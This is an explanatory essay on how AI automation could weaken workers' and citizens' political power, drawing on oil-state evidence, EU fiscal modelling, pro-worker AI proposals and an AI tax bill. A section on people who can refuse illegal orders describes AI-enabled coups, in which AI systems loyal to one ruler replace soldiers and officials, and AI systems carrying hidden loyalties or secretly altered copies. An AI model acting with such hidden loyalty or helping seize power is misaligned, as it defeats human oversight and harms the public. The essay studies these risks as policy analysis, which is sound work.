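Children and pensioners hold rights without working. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that EU governments paid cash benefits, including pensions, worth 17.6% of value added (roughly GDP before sales taxes) in 2023. Pensioners won their share of this money without threatening to stop work. They vote, many people feel that pensioners have earned their pensions, and few want to see old people in poverty.

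Pensioners and children, however, live among people who work. A 40-year-old who votes for generous pensions is also voting for her parents and her own old age. Children have parents who speak for them, and most will later work and pay taxes. Their position shows that a person's rights need not depend on that person's output, but it can't show how secure anyone's rights would be in a country that needed hardly anyone's work.

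Slavery is a harder case for the argument. Slaveholders in the American South depended heavily on enslaved people's labor, but used violence and law to take it without granting them rights. Needing people's work can lead to coercion as easily as to concessions. Being needed gives workers bargaining power only if they can refuse to work and survive the refusal, which takes legal freedom, savings or allies.

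Kulveit and colleagues claim only that being needed is part of what protects people, so neither case refutes their argument. But the cases show that the link between work and rights is loose, and that votes and laws provide some protection on their own.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments get much of their money as rent, or income from a resource such as oil, and don't need most of their citizens to work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI would put every government in a similar position. In their view, states and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. Once AI brings in the money, a government earns no return on schools, roads or fair courts. Parents may still prefer human teachers, but the state has less reason to pay for them.

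Oil money does not always lead to neglect. The comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* includes Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

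Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Rulers who feared a revolt, as Oman's did, spent more on their people. If that is correct, the threat of revolt can win people concessions even when the state doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also think AI would weaken people's position more than oil does, because AI does not run out and can replace the soldiers and administrators that an oil state still has to employ.

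### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Many oil-rich countries are dictatorships, but they might have been dictatorships anyway. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over long periods instead of comparing countries with one another. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they grew more reliant on natural resources, and in many of their tests, greater reliance was associated with less authoritarianism.

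Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data, which go back to 1800, and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or negotiated much better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Haber and Menaldo had averaged the strong effect in this short later period with little or no effect over the long period before it.

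*Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) also found a large effect, which came from changes in government revenue and not from resource income as such. This matters for the comparison with AI because if AI companies keep their profits, their owners gain power, but the government still needs other taxpayers. A government that taxes those profits heavily, perhaps to compensate displaced workers, becomes more like an oil state.

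Falling oil production tests the theory in the opposite direction. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose production peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a democracy index had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests became more common, as the theory predicts. Other events around the time of the peak could explain part of the change, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

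Overall, the evidence favors some effect of oil on democracy. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy worldwide, though the relationship varies considerably between regions and with countries' institutions. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) describes a narrower effect, in which oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

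Established democracies seem to cope much better with oil wealth. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that experienced oil shocks with similar countries that did not. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but not where it had been strong beforehand. Norway is the best-known example. An article on the economics website VoxEU attributes its success largely to the fact that it was a full democracy long before it found oil. Norway saved much of its oil income in a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

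Norway has always needed its people's work, though. Only about 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue in *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy* that the technical difficulty of drilling offshore also encouraged productive activity, so Norway's oil made skilled workers more valuable. Norway's experience shows that a strong democracy can manage a large windfall, but no oil state has faced the harder test of no longer needing most workers, officials or soldiers.

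### How much governments depend on taxes from work

European governments are still far from getting their revenue from AI the way some governments get theirs from oil. Bastani and colleagues estimate that EU countries tax labor income at an average of 37.0% and capital income at 19.6%. Tax revenue therefore grows more slowly than the economy when automation moves income from workers to owners. The researchers modeled the EU economy to estimate the effect on government budgets, excluding interest on public debt.

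In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education. Output grows by 12%, and the labor share falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Each point of that fall costs the government 0.174 points of revenue, the difference between the two tax rates, which adds 0.79 points to the deficit as a share of value added. Public services also become slightly more expensive relative to other goods, which brings the total increase to 0.87 points.

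The model's tax rates and income shares imply the following revenue, as a percentage of value added.

| Tax on | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Capital | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| Private consumption | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Total | 44.6 | 43.8 |

Even after this much automation, taxes on labor would bring in far more than taxes on capital. At the same tax rates, the two would raise equal amounts only if the labor share fell from 52% to about 35%, nearly four times the drop in the scenario. Governments would therefore have a financial interest in people's work for a long time, unless AI develops much faster than the scenario assumes.

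A government could also close the gap fairly easily by raising the average tax on capital from 19.6% to about 21.3%, if nothing else changed. That would help the budget but make the state slightly more dependent on owners of capital and less on workers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a larger shift of the same kind.

The deficit grows in this scenario because governments expand public services as people get richer and want more of them. If governments kept services at their old level, the deficit would fall by 1.54 points and private consumption would grow by 17%. Or they could expand services by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, which is less than the 11.3% people would want. Automation can therefore pay for better schools and hospitals, but whether people get them depends on their ability to demand them, which the model does not include.

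Ownership of the capital also affects the deficit. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds and pay their taxes in their own countries, the deficit grows by 2.9 points. This could happen in European countries that buy most of their AI from American companies. Those governments would lose revenue and depend on companies that their voters have little influence over. If governments could tax the income where the capital is used, the deficit would grow by only 0.8 points.

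These numbers don't measure political power, because the model has no elections or strikes. In the model, everyone who wants a job has one, and wages rise by 2.8%. If automation instead caused lasting unemployment, the budget would suffer more and workers would have less bargaining power.

### What a protected job is worth in a dispute

To preserve human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They would also consider limiting the assets AI systems can own and taxing AI revenue, partly to subsidize human participation in important sectors. Other proposals would strengthen people's influence directly, such as faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that represent a person's interests.

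They have serious doubts about the limits because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more it costs them, and a country that holds back alone may end up weaker than countries whose people have less influence. They expect such limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps" and write that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

A protected job may give its holder little lasting power. In a hypothetical case, a worker produces goods worth 100 a day and earns 60, so the company keeps 40. An AI system can produce the same goods for 20.

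| | Company keeps while the worker works | Company keeps during a strike | Effect of the strike on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 40 | 0 | Loses 40 a day |
| AI available and allowed | 40 | 80 | Gains 40 a day |
| AI available, but the law requires a person | 40 | 0 | Loses 40 a day |

Once the company may use the AI, a strike only gives it a reason to switch. The worker could keep the job by accepting a wage of 20, but could not bargain for more. A law that requires a person fully restores the worker's bargaining power. But the company would then gain 40 a day per worker from repeal, or 400,000 a day if it employs 10,000 such workers. If the AI's cost falls to 5, the gain rises to 55 per worker. The pressure to repeal the law therefore grows as AI improves.

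Workers could strike to defend the law. Suppose the company would need 100 days to install the AI after repeal. A strike over that period would cost it 4,000 per worker, but the extra profit from the AI would make up for this in another 100 days. The threat might deter a company that was short of cash, or a government facing an election, but it would not deter a company that could wait to recover its losses.

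Protecting workers' power by law is somewhat circular, since workers need political power to keep the law that gives them power. But all rights depend on law to some extent, including a company's ownership of its AI. A right is more secure when the people who benefit from it can defend it and few people have much to gain from ending it. A law that makes every customer pay for unnecessary work has many more potential opponents than the right to vote, and protects far fewer people.

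### Using the time

Supporters of slowing the replacement of workers can accept that protected jobs will not last and still argue that a delay keeps workers powerful long enough to win something more lasting, such as stronger courts, voting rights that are harder to weaken, or a share in the ownership of AI companies. Evidence from oil gives this argument some support. Countries that were already strong democracies when they found oil did well, so it matters whether good institutions come before the windfall.

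Ownership is attractive because people who lose their jobs would still receive income from their shares. A public fund like Norway's could hold the shares for everyone, though a later government could raid it or change who benefits. Shares that people own individually are harder to take back, but poor people may sell them early. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not guarantee power when the economy changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost influence to entrepreneurs.

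A general delay would be expensive. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, an economy without the additional automation would produce about 11% less. A country that postponed all of that automation for ten years would lose this output in each year when the automation would otherwise have been in use. Some of the lost output could have paid for pensions or a public fund.

Delay alone also does not produce reforms. Governments often failed to help displaced workers in the past, even though they still needed most people's labor, and workers whose jobs seem safe may not push for new institutions. Most people still have the bargaining power that a delay is meant to preserve, and they could use it now to demand ownership or stronger rights without first asking governments to slow AI. Slowing AI makes more sense if it is improving too fast for any legislature to act in time, or if a law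 ties the delay to specific reforms with a deadline.

### People who can refuse

Some people are a check on power regardless of how much they produce. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and a large workforce to keep the economy going. AI systems that surpassed human experts and controlled capable robots could replace all of them and be loyal to a single person. Strikes and civil disobedience after a coup might then have no effect, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

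Officers who refused orders have sometimes changed the outcome, but not always. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but officers of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army went in under other commanders, and the authorities imprisoned him.

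An illegal order is harder to keep secret when more officials have to know about it. Suppose each official who receives the order has a 1% chance of exposing it, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 90% if ten officials have to know, but about 1 in 23,000 if a thousand do. The true difference is smaller because real officials influence one another and a ruler can choose loyal ones. Stopping an order is harder than exposing it, because many people have to refuse at once.

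People can refuse an illegal order even if they aren't productive or good at catching a machine's errors. If an AI system could count votes for a fifth of what election workers cost, the workers would have little economic bargaining power, but as long as they still did the counting, a politician who wanted a false result would have to persuade or deceive them.

Keeping people in such roles costs much less than slowing automation everywhere. If a country kept 50,000 officials whom AI could replace, at $80,000 each, it would spend $4 billion a year, or about 0.01% of US GDP. Keeping human soldiers could be far riskier if an enemy had better autonomous weapons, because the country might lose a war. A government could still require human consent before the military acts inside the country, where foreign competition is a weaker reason not to.

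Employees can restrain companies in a similar way. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. Google listened partly because skilled engineers were hard to replace. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, so the protest affected the government less than it affected Google. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check, because a harmful business that good people avoid could staff itself with AI.

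Human discretion also has drawbacks. Soldiers have carried out past coups, and officials who can refuse an illegal order can also obstruct an elected government or take bribes. A country that keeps people in these roles because they can refuse orders still needs courts and legislatures to decide which refusals were justified.

Davidson and colleagues mainly recommend safeguards for AI systems, not the protection of jobs. They say developers should build systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders should check these systems for hidden loyalties. They also say governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. If these measures work, AI could refuse illegal orders at least as reliably as people do. But many copies of one system are likely to fail in the same way, and a person who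 secretly changes the system can change every copy at once. It is harder to corrupt a thousand officials together, which is a reason to keep some of them, at least until outsiders can verify what an AI system will refuse to do.

A government can keep people in its own offices and armed forces without telling private companies whom to employ. But the leaders these people might restrain often decide on staffing themselves, and they can present replacement as a way to save money. A rule that keeps people in these positions would therefore need to come from a legislature or a constitution, and a president or minister should not be able to waive it alone.

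## Steering AI toward helping workers and toward safety

A legislature can also try to influence which AI systems companies build. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies on AI and work into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Brakes delay the replacement of workers, while steers speed up the development of AI that helps workers or protects people from dangerous technologies, relative to other kinds of AI.

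*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) is a detailed proposal for steering AI toward helping workers. The three economists call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do.

### One capability, two products

Aircraft mechanics in the United States need specialized training, and their median pay was $79,000 in 2024. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine two products that a developer could make from an AI that can diagnose aircraft faults from pictures and sensor readings.

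One is a helmet with cameras and sensors. The AI makes the diagnosis and tells the wearer, who needs only basic tools and a willingness to follow directions, what to do. The airline therefore has no reason to keep paying a trained mechanic's wage. The developer hopes to eventually replace the wearer with a robot.

The other product is an assistant. A trained mechanic examines the aircraft and uploads photographs and notes. The AI suggests tests and repairs and fills in the paperwork, but the mechanic decides what to do. She can now deal with rare faults that she couldn't handle before, and practice on realistic cases that the AI generates.

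Even the assistant has drawbacks for senior mechanics, who face more competition because juniors can use it to do work that only seniors could do before.

Something similar happened when a company gave its customer support agents an AI that suggested replies. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 of the company's agents and found that those using the AI solved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little speed and gave slightly worse answers. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs, because a support team of fifty with the same average gain and no more queries than before would need only about 44 people.

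### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson sort technologies by what they do to workers' tasks.

| Kind of technology | Example | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Little change | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Little change | Unclear |
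| Automation: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling: less trained people do experts' tasks | A technician measures blood oxygen with a simple device | Unclear | Unclear |
| New task-creating: people do work that did not exist before | Fiber-optic networks need people to plan and install them | Rises | Yes |

A faster tool does not guarantee higher pay, because the price of the work may fall by more than output rises. New tasks, by contrast, create demand for expertise that few people have yet. More than six in ten Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. According to the three economists, such new work is the main reason labor's share of income rose for much of the twentieth century despite extensive automation.

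New work does not always go to the people who lose their old work. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared across much the same range of occupations as existing work. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

### Why companies might automate too much

The three economists think companies invest too little in pro-worker AI, though they admit the evidence is anecdotal. One reason they give is that automation can be profitable for a company even when it wastes resources. For example, a company might pay a technician $60 for a task she would do for $45, when a machine could do it for $55. Switching to the machine would save the company $5 but use $10 more in resources. Managers may also buy machines to weaken a union.

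AI developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading companies already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups often design products that those companies might buy. Many researchers also see the field's highest goal as building an AI that can do everything people can.

Another possible explanation, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider but doubt, is that assistants may be less profitable, especially if companies expect AI to do the whole job soon. Their case for assistants depends partly on AI's unreliability, since a system that works alone has to be right almost every time, while an assistant only has to be useful. This advantage shrinks as AI improves. The cases that mechanics upload to an assistant could also train a system that replaces them.

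### Nine proposals

| Area | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to encourage tools that support nurses, teachers and other staff |
| Government expertise | Set up a team of AI specialists to advise agencies |
| Research grants | Fund research on how people and AI can work well together |
| Prizes | Let developers compete for public money instead of building to a fixed specification |
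| Taxes | Tax labor and automation equally |
| Competition | Examine mergers more strictly and stop large companies from using low prices to drive out rivals |
| Workers' influence | Give workers a say in how employers use AI, and limit untested or intrusive systems |
| Rights over expertise | Give people more control over, and payment for, work that companies use to train AI |
| Licensing | Let less specialized workers do more with the help of AI, such as nurse practitioners doing some of doctors' work |

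The government has the most influence in health care and education because it pays for so much of both. In 2023, public insurance covered 43% of US health spending, or $2.1 trillion. Governments provide about 92% of school funding. A public insurer could, for example, pay for treatment by a nurse practitioner who uses an AI assistant.

In his essay *Will AI Replace Workers?* (2026), Acemoglu later added a tax on digital advertising, subsidies for demonstration projects and a market for high-quality data. He does not expect any one policy to be enough. According to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), he thinks a change of perspective matters more than any "silver bullet policy".

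### Is the definition consistent?

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Joshua Gans, the economist who coauthored *Training Your Replacement*, argues that the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that gives more people a skill can lower the pay of those who already had it. Education does the same. People who could read once earned a premium, and universal schooling removed it, but nobody thinks schooling was bad for workers.

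In a hypothetical economy, ten experts earn $100 a day each and 90 other workers earn $40 each, for a total of $4,600. An AI tool then lets 40 of the other workers do expert work, and expert pay falls to $70. Each original expert loses $30 a day, but the combined pay of the 50 experts and 50 remaining workers rises to $5,500. A government that supported only technologies that leave no worker worse off would reject this tool.

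Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson partly anticipate the objection. They classify tools that spread expertise as ambiguous, not harmful, and recognize that ride-hailing apps created opportunities for new drivers even as drivers' average pay fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. Their licensing proposal would deliberately expose established professionals to more competition. In practice, then, they accept some losses to established workers, but they do not say how large those losses may be.

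Gans also asks what market error the proposals would correct. Fossil fuels were too cheap because their price left out the cost of pollution, and he sees no equally clear error behind most of the nine proposals. The $60 technician's wage is one example of a market error, because it overstates what her work costs society. But that is a reason to make labor cheaper for employers, not a basis for choosing which AI products to fund.

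### Can officials predict which AI helps workers?

EIG doubts that anyone can tell in advance how a technology will affect workers. Officials would have to predict whether it will replace workers or help them, how much it will raise productivity, whether other companies will create jobs as a result, and which later inventions it might lead to. In 1964, the inventor of the laser still called it "a solution seeking a problem", but people now use lasers in surgery, manufacturing and telecommunications.

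AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) adds the example of cash machines. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and gave tellers other work, even though the machines had seemed likely to eliminate tellers. Many years later, banking by phone did reduce the number of tellers. A 1980 forecast of either outcome would have been wrong for part of the time.

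One of Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's own examples supports this objection. A start-up has made an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The economists suspect the two tools are technically similar and differ mainly in what their makers intended. They do not know which approach employers will eventually prefer, so a government could subsidize the cleaners' assistant and later find employers using it for surveillance.

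Some policies require more prediction than others. Research grants for pro-worker AI require officials to label technologies, while equal taxes and stricter merger rules do not. Public schools and hospitals have to choose which AI to buy anyway, and they can ask their staff what would help.

Another problem is who would do the steering. Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, complains that Acemoglu and Johnson's earlier book never answers this. EIG fears that the largest AI companies would write the rules, because they know more than regulators and could use the rules to keep out smaller rivals. In an October 2026 exchange with Gans, Acemoglu answers that democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology that will affect so many people. That answers who should have authority, but voters and legislators cannot predict a technology's effects any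 better than officials can.

The three economists do not claim that policy can steer AI with great precision. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Autor spoke of steering "modestly", and Acemoglu said government could not do it alone.

### Living standards and bad jobs

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* argues that living standards rise largely because people learn to do old tasks with less labor. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can produce something else, and society has more overall. ITIF also asks why anyone would want to preserve exhausting or dull jobs. Cashiers, hand packers and customer service representatives, for example, report low job satisfaction in surveys.

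Most displaced workers find new jobs. In the government survey that ITIF cites, about 66% of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again. Among those aged 25 to 54, the share was 74.5%. Most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before. But that comparison leaves out people who found only part-time work and the roughly one-third of displaced workers who were not working.

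Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say there is nothing fundamentally wrong with automation, and they call three of their five kinds of technology ambiguous. ITIF overstates their position when it accuses them of rejecting those three and one other. The two sides actually disagree about whether markets already produce the right mix of technologies. ITIF would follow the usual economic advice, which is to let companies automate and to spend more on helping people change jobs.

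### When steering beats redistribution

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) uses a formal model to compare steering technology with producing as much as possible and then redistributing the gains. In the model, redistribution works best if the government can move money between people at no cost, but steering makes sense when such transfers are impossible or wasteful.

In an invented example, an economy has one owner, one worker and a choice of two technologies. The technology that replaces more labor produces more in total, but the worker earns more under the other.

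| | Owner | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-replacing technology | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Labor-using technology | 56 | 40 | 96 |
| Labor-replacing technology, with a costless transfer | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Labor-replacing technology, if 40% of the transfer is lost | 53.3 | 40 | 93.3 |

Steering toward the labor-using technology reduces output by 4 units. A transfer that gives the worker the same income is better if it wastes less than 4 units, or about 29% of what the owner pays. The waste could come from administration or from people working less because of higher taxes. If the legislature won't pass the transfer, steering is the only way to help the worker.

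Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering AI is worth more when it helps poorer workers, and when demand grows strongly as prices fall. Lowering the prices of goods that poor people buy can also help. Surprisingly, when production needs both workers and machines, improving the machines can raise wages more than making workers more productive does, because better machines make workers the scarcer of the two.

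In the 2026 version of their paper, the benefits of steering grow at first as technology makes labor less valuable, but beyond a certain point they shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. Suppose AI improves until the labor-replacing technology produces 1,000 units and pays the worker only 10, while the alternative produces 900 and pays her 20. Steering would then reduce output by 100 units to give her 10 more. A transfer could give her the same 10 by taking less than 17 from the owner, even if 40% of it were lost.

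*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two futures that roughly match the two sides of this turning point. In one, people move to new kinds of work and need help with the change. In the other, human expertise has lost its economic value, and the main problem is keeping democracy stable without a labor market that spreads income widely. Korinek's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, published by INET, recommends preparing for both futures by steering AI toward helping workers now and using the time gained to set up other sources of income, such as public ownership of shares in AI companies.

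### Differential development

Steering can also aim at safety. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He thinks people will eventually develop most of the important technologies that are possible, as long as research continues. If so, nobody can block a dangerous technology forever, but governments may be able to get the protection developed first.

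Suppose a tool for designing dangerous viruses would arrive in 10 years, and technology for making vaccines within days would arrive in 14. People would be exposed for four years. If governments halved the speed of all research, the two would arrive in 20 and 28 years, leaving people exposed for eight. If governments instead sped up only the vaccine technology, by five years, it would arrive a year before the virus tool. The order in which technologies arrive can therefore matter more than the overall speed of research, although slower research also leaves more time for other preparations.

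In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues describe three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the risky technology safer, defend people against it, or replace it with something less harmful, as solar panels can replace coal plants. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, calling for faster progress on defenses such as clean indoor air and secure software. In 2025 he added that governments might need a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

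None of these proposals is mainly about jobs. Buterin's comes closest, because he prefers AI with close human guidance to AI that acts on its own, but his concern is human control, not wages. Steering for safety can even conflict with steering for workers. An AI that develops vaccines without laboratory staff protects the public but replaces workers. An assistant that makes chemists more capable is good for them as workers, but it can also help one who wants to make a poison.

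### Would slower workplace adoption make AI safer?

AI companies pay for new models partly with money from customers, so a law that discouraged companies from replacing workers might also slow the development of dangerous abilities. The size of this effect depends on investors. In a hypothetical example, an AI company earns $20 billion a year, half of it from customers who replace workers, and spends $40 billion a year on development. An automation tax reduces sales to those customers by a fifth, which costs the company $2 billion. If the company cuts development spending by the same amount, that spending falls by 5%. If it would otherwise double every year, the cut delays each level of spending by only about four weeks.

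The delay would be much longer if investors had been counting on AI to replace workers on a large scale. If they withdrew enough money to halve the company's spending, the delay would be a year. More generally, if spending fell by a share *c*, the delay in years would be log₂(1 / (1 − *c*)). A modest tax on today's uses would probably have little effect, while a credible law against replacing most workers could have a large one.

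Slower adoption could also leave institutions less prepared. Hospitals, insurers and courts learn about AI's failures by dealing with them. If AI companies keep improving their models with investors' money while workplaces hold back, people will have less experience with AI when they start using much stronger systems. AI companies with fewer customers might also use the spare computing power for their own research.

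Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, opposes Acemoglu's idea of confining AI to safe uses because it would leave experiments to a few organizations. He would rather deal with problems as they appear. That approach works for mistakes that people can correct afterwards, such as a wrong refund, but not for an engineered pandemic. Years of experience with AI in customer support would do little to prepare anyone for one.

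Rules for the most capable models and the computers that train them are a more direct way to prevent such dangers than a tax on replacing workers. Slowing the replacement of workers should be judged mainly by its effects on workers and their influence.

### AI that does AI research

AI research is a special case because the work produces better AI. Replacing a support agent with AI lets a company answer queries more cheaply, but replacing an AI researcher may help to build a stronger system that can take over even more of the research. AI companies already use their own models for much of their programming.

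Suppose a company's research project takes ten weeks, six for people to write code and interpret results and four for computers to run experiments. If AI does the people's work in one week, the project takes five weeks and the company can do twice as many projects a year. Even if AI did that work instantly, each project would take four weeks, so progress could be at most 2.5 times as fast. Better AI might find ways to learn more from fewer experiments, which would raise the limit.

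Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 whether this process could keep accelerating without more computer chips. The answer depends on how much harder it gets to find improvements. Each round of progress can come faster than the last if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, but progress slows down if efficiency less than doubles. The evidence they reviewed leaned toward acceleration, but it was thin.

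An automation tax would do little to slow AI research, because an AI company cares more about the speed of its research than about the cost. Protecting researchers' jobs would not be enough either. An assistant that lets each researcher run ten times as many experiments is about as pro-worker as a tool can be, but it could speed up AI development as much as replacing them would.

Rules for AI research would therefore need to address both the speed of progress and how well people understand it. A government could require companies to report how much of their research AI does and to have people examine major changes before training a new model. It could also encourage companies to automate safety testing before other research, a form of differential development. There is still a reason to keep many human researchers, because they can object to a dangerous project or report it. However, people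 who approve an AI's experiments are as prone to over-reliance as any other reviewers.

### What successful steering would look like

Solar power is the best-known case of governments changing the direction of technology. In 2000, Germany began guaranteeing owners of new solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and other countries adopted similar policies. Manufacturers expanded and learned to make panels more cheaply. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found in 2018 that the cost of solar modules fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. They attributed roughly 60% of the decline to policies that enlarged the market.

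This success was expensive and did not achieve everything governments wanted. By 2017, German customers were paying a surcharge of almost seven cents per kilowatt-hour for renewable energy. The US government lost about half a billion dollars on a loan to Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011. Global carbon emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024, because people largely used the cheap solar power in addition to coal, oil and gas.

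Solar power was also easier to steer than AI. Officials knew a solar panel would generate electricity without burning coal, whoever bought it, but the same AI program can help workers at one company and replace them at another.

It is also unclear whether governments should steer AI by creating demand, as they did for solar panels, or by funding research. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) found that in US manufacturing, new technical knowledge led to more innovation, while growing demand did not. But the resulting technologies affected labor and capital differently, so research funding can have unintended effects on workers.

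A government can succeed in spreading a technology without making sure it helps the people who have to use it, as happened in the US with electronic health records. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt them, and the share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. Yet a 2016 study by Christine Sinsky and colleagues found that doctors spent almost two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients.

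Good evidence for steering AI would therefore have to include its effects on workers. Before funding a tool for teachers, officials could publish a prediction of its effect on pay, hiring and students' results. They could then give the tool to randomly chosen schools and compare them with the others after several years. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are helping to develop a tool for teachers that suggests groups and lesson plans based on students' difficulties. They plan to test it first in India and later in Kenya and Nigeria.

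To show that they can choose well in general, officials would have to make correct predictions about many tools rather than one, including tools they declined to fund. Developers would also have to build more tools of the same kind without a subsidy, as solar manufacturers eventually did. If the tools that officials favored helped workers no more than the ones they rejected, the money would be better spent on lowering payroll taxes, which doesn't require such predictions.

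## Token taxes, dismissal rules and the fear of foreign competition

Officials can tax AI use without predicting which tools will help workers, because the tax applies to every tool. The best-known version is the token tax. AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies often bill business customers by the token. A token tax adds a government charge to that bill.

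### The Casar bill

In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to tax AI and spend the money on public jobs. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, says it would apply to certain companies that develop large AI models, sell access to them or modify them. Each would owe the larger of two amounts:

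- 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process
- 3% of what customers pay for its AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies

Casar explained in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* that using two measures stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. In an ordinary sale, a company owes 3% of what it collects, because customers pay about what the tokens are worth. It owes 2% of the tokens' value instead once that value exceeds 1.5 times what it collects. A company that processes $150 million worth of tokens but collects only $80 million, because many people use its chatbot for free, would owe $3 million instead of $2.4 million.

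A business can also use AI without buying tokens by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), that business would pay the tax itself, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

The rates depend on an unemployment measure called U-4, which also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they won't find one. The 2% and 3% rates apply while U-4 is at or below 5%, and both rise if it goes higher. Ordinary unemployment was 4.0% in November, so the lowest rates would probably apply today. The rates rise with unemployment whatever its cause, so a recession caused by an oil shock would raise the tax. A graduate who takes a worse job because of AI would not affect it, because U-4 counts only people without work.

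All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care, building homes and repairing infrastructure. The jobs would be full-time, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could pay for training.

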